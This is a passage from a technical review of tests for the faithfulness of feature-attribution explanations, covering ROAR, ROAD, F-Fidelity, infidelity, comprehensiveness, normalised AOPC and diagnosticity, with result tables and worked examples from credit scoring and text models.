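Their analysis uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an altered image $x'$, its class $C$ and the mask $M$,

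$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second. If the removed pixels blend in, the last two terms nearly cancel.

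Rong and colleagues therefore fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each adjacent pixel by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. Some neighbours are missing too, so the method solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise exact averages. The filled images are also closer to what the original network was trained on, which makes it possible to skip retraining. The test is called ROAD, for "remove and debias".

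The researchers ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and checked whether the rankings agreed:

| Rank correlation between | Single fill colour | Noisy averages |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the most and the least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Testing with and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
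| Testing with and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. A test is hard to trust if its result depends on the order in which features are removed, though agreement between versions of the test doesn't prove that any of them is right.

The new filling also changed how the methods ranked. When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked last of four variants with a single fill colour but first with noisy averages. Its masks were the ones that gave almost 80% accuracy on their own. Leakage may therefore explain part of ROAR's poor result for SmoothGrad, although Hooker and colleagues used larger and more varied photographs.

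ROAD doesn't transfer directly to tabular data, where columns don't have neighbours the way pixels do. A tester could predict the missing value from correlated columns, but if one of them nearly duplicates the removed column, the prediction would restore most of the information the test removed, as with conditional sampling.

### Blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem with the shape of the mask. They compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses the model. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a single random rectangle of the same total area was removed. Scattered gaps are easy to fill from the surrounding pixels, while a large hole can hide the whole bird.

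Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. They conclude that a better score doesn't show that a map contains more information about the model.

Blurring removes information from a map, but it may still make the ranking more accurate, because averaging neighbouring scores can reduce random error. The rectangle is stronger evidence because it beat scattered pixels without using the model. It also suggests that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have succeeded simply because they removed whole objects rather than scattered pixels. A fairer random baseline would remove areas shaped like those the attribution selects.

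Correlated columns could cause a similar bias in tabular data. Deleting every column related to income would reduce a retrained model's performance more than deleting one column from each of several correlated groups.

### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question the usual form of the off-distribution objection. They argue that, for a given trained model, the output undoubtedly changed because the tester replaced some features. A model familiar with the altered input would have been trained on different data, so it would be a different model.

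They also object to such inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from data. A model's output for an unfamiliar input also depends on its random starting weights and on choices its designers made for other reasons. Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester explains its predictions by replacing the word with a special blank symbol. The network never saw that symbol during training, so its output for the symbol is mostly an accident, yet every explanation uses that output as its point of comparison.

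As a remedy, they add a copy of each training text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with randomly removed words.

The explanation scores changed much more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best explanations found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the newly trained ones. Some rankings of methods also reversed. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors (a method that looks for words that almost guarantee the prediction) had a better, meaning lower, sufficiency score than LIME for ordinary models, with 11.9 against LIME's 20.0. After the new training, LIME did better, with 27.1 against 31.0 for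 Anchors.

These changes don't measure the off-distribution error alone, because a network trained on incomplete texts may depend less on any few words. Some of the fall in comprehensiveness could therefore reflect a real difference in the model. Unlike with ROAR, a developer can deploy the newly trained model and test explanations of that same model, one prediction at a time, but this doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

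Hase and colleagues also compared ways of removing words from the inputs to ordinary models. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 percentage points more than the best alternative, even though it sounds like the safest choice. They used accuracy to judge how unfamiliar the altered texts were, but it is a rough guide here because a plausible new word can change the correct answer.

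A tester can instead train a separate model on incomplete inputs and use it only as an evaluator. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced such an evaluator, EVAL-X, to catch explanations that merely encode the prediction in their choice of words. Hase and colleagues object that its results may not apply to the model in use. EVAL-X can also miss the kind of explanation it was designed to catch. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film-review predictions built from words associated with the predicted label. They used nothing from the model except that label, yet explanations of 10 to 100 words passed both of EVAL-X's checks.

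### F-Fidelity

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of the model by briefly training it further on inputs with parts removed at random. The removals don't depend on any explanation, so the copy can't learn from them which parts of an input an attribution method tends to rank highly. They use the same copy to evaluate every method they compare.

The test then limits how much it removes. If an input has $n$ parts and the explanation selects the top $s$, the test removes a random selection of

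$$\min(\alpha s, \beta n)$$

parts from those $s$, where $\alpha$ is the intended share of the explanation and $\beta$ is the largest share of the input removed during fine-tuning. For example, with $n = 1{,}000$, $s = 400$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the test would remove 100 parts at a time instead of 200. The score is the average loss of accuracy over many such removals. A second score does the same with the parts outside the top $s$, where a small loss is better.

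Zheng and colleagues checked the test by replacing increasing proportions of an explanation with random noise, which gave them several versions whose correct order they knew. The table shows how well each test recovered that order on images when it removed important pixels. The signs are the opposite of the paper's, so 1 means the order was perfect and −1 means it was completely reversed. Grad-CAM is the activation-based method from the study of body joints.

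| Explanation and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | Limited removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ordered the Grad-CAM versions almost exactly backwards on CIFAR-100, so the noisiest explanations looked best. F-Fidelity's order was much better but still contained some errors. In the other three rows, limiting the removal was enough to produce a perfect order, so fine-tuning added nothing. Fine-tuning did help on boiler sensor readings, where it raised the correlation for removing unimportant parts from 0.53 to 0.86.

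On two text datasets, plain removal also recovered the order perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring the model's accuracy with random parts of the input missing. If accuracy stays high, the simpler test is good enough. The same precaution would suit the Gaussian-noise test, where one could add the noise to random columns of labelled data and check whether the model still predicts well.

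Limited removal can miss redundant evidence, as when any one of ten selected words is enough for the prediction.

### Other designs since 2024

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, delete only one square patch of an image at a time. They fine-tune the network on images, half of which lack one random patch. They then use a rank correlation to compare the drop in output from deleting each patch with the total attribution inside it. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 76.9% on complete images, and from 41.9 to 54.0% on images missing the patch whose deletion did the most damage. Deleting one patch at a time keeps the inputs close to the fine-tuning data, but it misses evidence that appears in two patches.

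Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, replaces the model's raw class scores $z$ for an incomplete input with $Wz + b$. They fit the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the complete input as often as possible. With two classes, they fit only six numbers. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and they also applied it to tree ensembles on tabular medical data.

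MCal can correct a general bias towards predicting "healthy", but the evidence that it improves explanations is weaker than it looks. Sridhar and colleagues judged the explanations by sufficiency, which improves when the model keeps its original prediction on an incomplete input, and MCal's training pushes the outputs towards that result.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) also avoids retraining. It regenerates the input without the content in question and compares the result with that of deleting the same amount of content at random.

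*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) separates output changes that last from those that occur only while an input is incomplete. The method compares two versions of an input, such as one object against two backgrounds, and uncovers both in matching steps. If the complete versions get different outputs, differences along the way count as evidence when they point in the same direction as the final difference and as contradiction when they point the other way. If the complete versions get nearly the same output, any difference along the way counts as fragility. In tests on photographs, changing only how they were uncovered raised the total response by nearly 80%, though evidence barely changed and fragility more than quadrupled. A test that averages absolute changes would count the whole increase as importance.

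### Dependence or information

The designs differ in which model produces the outputs, and this determines what their results can show.

| Test | Model that produces the outputs | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | The original | How this model responds to small changes |
| Plain deletion, ROAD | The original | How this model responds when features are replaced |
| Hase and colleagues | The original, if its developer trained it on incomplete inputs | The same, with less influence from accidents of training |
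| F-Fidelity, Hesse and colleagues | A fine-tuned copy | What a closely related model depends on |
| ROAR | A new model for each ranking and level | What information remains for a model to use |

A lender explaining a refusal has to describe the model that scored the applicant, so it needs one of the first three. ROAR suits a hospital deciding which measurements it can stop collecting, because the hospital can retrain its model on the remaining measurements.

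The fine-tuned copies are a compromise, and their value depends on how closely they resemble the original. The three income models in the previous section show that similar accuracy is not enough to establish this resemblance. Before applying a copy's results to the original, a tester should at least compare how both models respond to small changes in each feature.

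## Experiments that check the tests themselves

Tests based on noise, deletion and retraining often give the best scores to different attributions, and nobody knows the true explanation of a complicated model to check them against. Researchers have therefore run experiments on the tests themselves, checking whether a test gives consistent results, trying it on models simple enough to explain exactly, using it on explanations that should score badly, and comparing its results with those of other tests.

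### Consistency

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their checks from psychological testing, where a test must be reliable before anyone asks whether it measures the right thing. They trained a network that classified the small CIFAR-10 pictures with 86% accuracy, and explained its predictions with four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. They scored the explanations with AOPC, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first, and with a test that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the changes in output with the attributions. They ran each test twice, replacing pixels once with the average colour and once with random colours.

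One of their checks treats every image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods. It measures how well the judges agree using Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Another check correlates the scores that two tests give to the same explanations.

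The tests could be unreliable on individual images, and choices such as the replacement colour significantly affected the scores. The tests also did not seem to measure the same property. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that published rankings of attribution methods can be untrustworthy. However, they studied only one network, and alpha could also be low because the best method really does differ from image to image.

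They left out test-retest reliability, which is whether a repeated test gives the same score, because their models and attribution methods involved no randomness. This reliability matters for tests that use random noise. In *The Directed Prediction Change* (2025), Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues examined it for infidelity, the squared-error measure introduced earlier, on photographs of skin lesions. They computed each score 64 times from different random samples of 20 to 640 perturbations. Without a large sample, the repeated scores varied so much that many attribution methods were hard to tell apart.

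### Models simple enough to explain exactly

If a model is transparent, an experimenter can work out the correct explanation and see whether a test gives it the top score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied fidelity measures to transparent models and concluded, as quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, that such measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

This kind of check has two weaknesses. Results from simple models may not carry over to complicated ones, which is why Tomsett and colleagues gave it up after trying it in early experiments. The experimenter also has to decide which explanation is correct, and even a complete formula can support several explanations, as in the credit model at the start.

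The second weakness affects the work of Iselborn and colleagues. They distinguish guided tests, which perturb features in the order of their attributions, from unguided tests such as infidelity, which perturb features at random. Their guided test replaces each feature in turn with its average, once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in reverse, and measures the area between the two curves. They applied it to linear models and neural networks trained on the HELOC credit data and on the skin photographs. On the linear models, the gradient scored little better than random attributions, even though the gradient of a linear model is its weights. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP did much better.

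OpenXAI had found the opposite on HELOC, where the gradient did best under Gaussian noise and SHAP was close to random. Hama and colleagues showed that the best order for a linear model under replacement follows $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and Iselborn and colleagues proved a matching result for integrated gradients. The weight alone doesn't show whether an applicant's value is above or below the average, so ordering features by signed weight is almost useless for this test.

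They regard the gradient's low score as a fault in the test when the aim is to explain local behaviour. Their remedy multiplies each change in output by the sign of the attribution and by the direction in which the feature moved. In a linear model, the change then becomes

$$\text{sign}(\phi_i)\, w_i\, |x_i - x'_i|$$

which is positive whenever the attribution has the same sign as the slope. The gradient now did best on the linear models, while SHAP often fell below random on HELOC. The reason is that a contribution has the same sign as the slope only when the feature is above its average, so the new test treats many of SHAP's signs as mistakes. The change replaced a test of contribution with one that is closer to sensitivity, although the distance from the average still affects the result.

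Iselborn and colleagues then compared the directed test with infidelity under Gaussian noise. Low infidelity and a high directed score are both good, so the two should correlate negatively. They analysed LIME separately because they had tried so many settings for it.

| Model | Correlation for the other methods | Correlation across LIME's settings |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
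| HELOC, network | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| Skin photographs, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin photographs, network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

They explain the two exceptions by noting that many LIME settings had nearly identical infidelity, and that a few produced attributions close to zero, which the two tests treat differently. They conclude that these cases support the directed test. This is too generous, because a comparison that counts agreement with infidelity as support and disagreement as a fault in infidelity can't produce evidence against the directed test. The directed test has a clearer advantage in speed. It needed 40 model runs per explanation instead of 640 and was typically about ten times as fast.

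### Explanations that should lose

A weaker check requires only two explanations whose order is known. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the higher score to the more faithful explanation:

$$P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that test $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful than $v$. Pairing attributions with random explanations, which are almost certainly less faithful, gives pairs with a known order. If the chance that a pair's assumed order is wrong is less than $\varepsilon$, the error in the estimated diagnosticity is also less than $\varepsilon$.

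*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) measured the diagnosticity of faithfulness metrics on four text datasets. Comprehensiveness scored 0.394 and sufficiency 0.349. Softer versions of the two, which partly mask each word instead of removing it entirely, scored 0.529 and 0.462. Comprehensiveness also scored higher than sufficiency in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

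These numbers are low, since tossing a coin would score 0.5. Ties may account for part of this. In the credit model at $k = 1$, a random ranking puts missed payments first a third of the time and so ties with the best ranking. If ties count as failures, even a perfect test has a diagnosticity of 0.67 there. It would be more worrying if some of the attributions were no better than random. Diagnosticity is calculated on the assumption that they were better, so a low score could come from either a bad test or a bad attribution.

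*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) avoids part of this problem by editing the model. It extends diagnosticity to explanations written in ordinary language. If a stored fact that Rihanna is a singer leads a language model to output that she isn't a researcher, a faithful explanation should mention singing. By editing stored facts, the experimenter can partly control which explanation is faithful.

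Distinguishing an explanation from a random one is also easier than distinguishing two serious attribution methods. The F-Fidelity study set a harder task by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations, but the correct order of these explanations is known only if the original was good, because adding noise to a useless explanation doesn't make it worse. PGI would probably be poor at detecting mild damage, since GPT-4's misordered rankings still had a nearly perfect PGI.

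### Judging a test by its winner

Theory can also suggest which method should score best. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that integrated gradients does worse than random in ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. They think this counts against ROAR, because integrated gradients has strong theoretical support.

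Their explanation is that ROAR removes the features with the highest signed scores and leaves those with large negative scores in place. Features with negative scores can still be relevant to the correct class. Suppose part of a bird slightly raises a network's score for "kite" but raises its scores for other birds much more. That part lowers the probability of "kite", so its attribution is negative, but a retrained network can still use it to recognise the kite. The Gaussian-noise test avoids this problem because it ranks features by absolute value.

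Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked features instead of removing them. The version that needs the least compute retrains only the network's final layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the usual training time, which makes it about 100 times as fast as full retraining. They also run a version that removes features by absolute value, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. On handwritten digits, the area was 72.5 for integrated gradients, 39.5 for SmoothGrad and 26.0 for the gradient. On CIFAR-10, it was 20.0, 5.2 and −1.4.

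Cai and colleagues take the match with theory as evidence that the new tests work. But researchers who accept a test because integrated gradients scores highest on it can't then use the test to show that integrated gradients is good. This problem appeared on a larger image network called SwinT, where integrated gradients scored only 3.3 and a smoothed version scored 30.1. Cai and colleagues blamed the attribution method, partly because effects can cancel along the straight line from the baseline. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, integrated gradients gives both features zero at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, although changing either one alone would change the output. They may well be right, but a low score for the same method had earlier counted against ROAR. The argument about negative scores is better evidence for the new tests than which method scores highest.

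### When two tests reverse the order

Unguided tests treat an attribution as a prediction of how perturbing the input will change the model's output. DFKI's catalogue sorts these tests by how they perturb the input and how they compare the predicted change with the actual change. Infidelity, for example, uses the squared error between the two.

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura introduced in 2020, repeatedly picks a random set $S$ of $n$ features and replaces them with baseline values. It then correlates the drop in output with the total attribution of the replaced features:

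$$\text{Corr}_S\Big(f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $x^{\setminus S}$ is the input after the replacement. A score of 1 means that the totals are an increasing linear function of the drops. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but can greatly increase infidelity.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small example in which tests reverse each other's rankings. A model has four features, each present or absent, and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing only the first feature lowers the output by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The features interact, so the output depends on which pair remains:

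- It is 1 with only the first and second features.
- It is 7 with only the second and third.
- It is 6 with only the third and fourth.
- It is 5 with only the first and fourth.

The table lists scores for their three attributions and for a fourth, which is the first multiplied by ten. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation remove one feature at a time here, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two features.

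| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher) | Sufficiency (lower) | Comprehensiveness (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | −0.10 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | −0.36 | 14 | 19 |
| D: (120, 30, 20, 10) | 3,199.5 | 1.00 | 19 | 14 |

Attribution A exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature individually, so it has a perfect infidelity score. However, its top two features alone support an output of only 1, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness both rank A below B and C. These two metrics rank B and C in opposite orders. Infidelity ranks D far below C, while faithfulness correlation ranks D far above C. None of these results contains a calculation error or random noise.

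Reporting two such measures together can reveal more than either alone. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) tested a replacement for gradients on 1,000 photographs and three networks. One version of the method reduced average infidelity by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5. Faithfulness correlation also improved, which is reassuring because a change in the size of the attributions could reduce infidelity without improving their pattern.

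### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues describe every test of a fixed model by three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one score.

| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | Squared error of the predicted change | Average |
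| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of $n$ features replaced | Drop in output, paired with total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | Drop in output | None needed for one comparison |
| PGI | Inputs with noise on the top $k$ features, for each $k$ | Absolute change in output | Average |
| PGU | Inputs with noise on all other features | Absolute change in output, where less is better | Average |

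In this scheme, changing PGI's noise scale or range of $k$ changes the comparisons, while squaring the gap, as Gajewski and colleagues do, changes the assessment. Using 10,000 draws instead of 100 changes none of the scheme's three parts and only estimates the same quantity more precisely.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement between tests comes from the three choices, not from measurement error. This affects how to interpret the findings of Tomsett and colleagues. Low agreement between two tests is a problem if both are supposed to measure the same quantity. Tests that check different claims should be expected to show low agreement, and more random draws would not raise it. The scheme doesn't cover ROAR, which replaces the model as well as the inputs.

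The purpose of the explanation may determine the choices if faithfulness does not. Shanklin and colleagues examine this for credit-denial notices. The Wells Fargo procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved person's score among factors such as credit history. The factors with the largest shares are listed in the notice.

There are good reasons to choose an approved person close to the approval threshold as the reference here. The notice should help applicants see where they fell short, and one of the regulator's example methods compares an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its illustration uses a profile well inside the approved range.

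How attributions should treat interactions between features remains an open question. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

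Ranking factors by their individual effects isn't a complete solution. It puts the two interacting factors first, even though correcting both lowers the score by no more than correcting one. Correcting the delinquency and one of the interacting factors lowers the score by 7, the most of any pair. Individual effects can also miss a reason completely when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule for such cases. They ask anyone who uses Shapley values to explain why shares of responsibility should decide which reasons an applicant sees.

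### Comparing scores across models

Researchers often use these tests to decide which of two models is easier to explain. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) showed that this comparison can be misleading. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language networks, trained to classify the same texts. They masked words in order of their integrated gradients until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is higher when fewer words must be masked to change the class.

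The two models were almost equally good at classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless, with macro F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but fidelity was 30.4 for BERT and 11.8 for RoBERTa. In 86% of cases, RoBERTa kept the same prediction however many words the researchers masked, compared with 9% for BERT. About nine in ten comments in this dataset are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's low fidelity may therefore show that it resists irrelevant changes, which is usually a good property.

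Masking more words can also push a prediction back towards its original value. In a positive film review, masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the model's confidence from 99.1% to 71.7%, but masking two more words raised it to 94.8%. Crothers and colleagues found that the networks' internal representations of heavily masked texts were very different from those of ordinary texts, so each model's output on masked texts is hard to predict. They consider the scores useful for comparing explanations of one model but not for comparing models.

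Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the problem exists even without unusual inputs. Take two linear models with four features, all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

With the correct attributions and features removed one at a time, comprehensiveness averages 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$. $f_2$ scores higher only because it relies on fewer features. The same happens with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, where a perfect ranking has an average PGI of 0.040 for $f_1$ and 0.058 for $f_2$.

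Interactions between features shift the lowest and highest possible scores further. Edin and colleagues compared a model that needs only one feature from each of two pairs with a model that needs both features from each pair. The possible scores ran from 0.325 to 0.6 for the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second. A score of 0.6 is therefore the best possible for the first model but below the minimum for the second.

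Their remedy places each score between the lowest and highest that any ordering of the features could achieve:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

This resembles the share calculated earlier for SHAP, except that zero now means the worst ordering instead of a random one. For short texts, they tried every ordering. For longer texts, they used beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the most promising. Keeping five partial orderings at each step was enough for most datasets, but news articles required 1,000. A text of 100 words took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor.

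They applied this to twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible score was typically around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. The next table shows how closely the rankings before and after normalisation agree, where 1 means the order is identical.

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Ranking of attribution methods: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
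|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising mostly affected the comparison of models. For one model and one text, it can't change the ranking of the attribution methods, because it subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same number. It can change the ranking only when scores are averaged across texts, by giving some texts more weight.

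Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared unnormalised scores across models, including the study by Hase and colleagues in the previous section. Hase and colleagues used a search to find their best comprehensiveness scores, so those scores are rough estimates of each model's upper limit. They dropped sharply after training on incomplete texts, which shows that training can change that limit substantially.

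Some differences remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that attribution methods don't capture, but they haven't tested this. Normalising also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. If a model's outputs on masked text are erratic, the search for the highest and lowest scores will find the most erratic ones.

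### Rankings built to maximise the score

A search for the ranking with the best possible score shows the limit on that score, and the ranking it finds is itself an explanation. Gajewski and colleagues built such rankings one feature at a time, using the squared gap. This greedy procedure doesn't guarantee the best ranking, but it nearly always beat SHAP on the squared gap.

That result alone is weak evidence, since the procedure was designed to raise this score. The study's two other checks are more useful. The first replaced the top-ranked features with random values from the same columns, averaged 100 predictions, and measured the model's error. The second measured the error of new models trained without those features. In both, a larger error means that the ranking had found more important features. The table gives the results for the larger models, using the ranking built for $\sigma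 = 0.1$. The last two rows show the results of removing only the top feature.

| Check (higher is better) | Wine: SHAP | Greedy | Housing: SHAP | Greedy | Parkinson's: SHAP | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.013 | 0.024 | 335 million | 421 million | 2.74 | 4.43 |
| Error after randomising | 0.944 | 0.922 | 132,000 | 141,200 | 8.87 | 8.96 |
| Error after retraining | 0.670 | 0.621 | 80,900 | 71,900 | 7.22 | 6.75 |

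The greedy ranking's advantage of 26 to 85% on the squared gap mostly disappeared under randomisation. Gajewski and colleagues found no significant difference on the wine and Parkinson's data. On the housing data, the greedy rankings built for noise scales of 0.1 and 0.3 did better than SHAP, but the one built for a scale of 1 did worse. After retraining, SHAP did better almost everywhere. Retraining measures the information in a feature that the other features can't replace. Small noise around one input doesn't reveal this, so there was no particular reason to expect a ranking built from such noise to do well.

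In 2022, Zhou and Shah used search to find the explanations that score best for text models, and Edin and colleagues adapted their search to find the limits. If searching for the best score on a test can produce an explanation, the test is also an attribution method, and the scores of other methods may only show how closely they resemble it. Cai and colleagues cite similar work from 2024 by Wang and Wang, who found that removal orders built to maximise the change in prediction can fail to describe how the model behaves.

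One reply is that the search is legitimate if the score defines the goal. If someone wants to know which three features would move the output most under a certain amount of noise, the answer is the set with the largest gap. An attribution method designed for another purpose could at best find the same set. Hase and colleagues, for example, searched for explanations that are as good as possible by a stated criterion.

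The reply doesn't help when the score is a proxy for something else. In the earlier example of a flat S-shaped curve, a search with $\sigma = 0.05$ would rank the trivial feature first. This ranking is correct for noise of that size, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what determined the prediction. A developer who builds or selects explanations by their PGI should therefore disclose this and evaluate them with a different test, as Gajewski and colleagues did. The ranking found by the search can still serve as the upper reference point for other methods scored with the same test.
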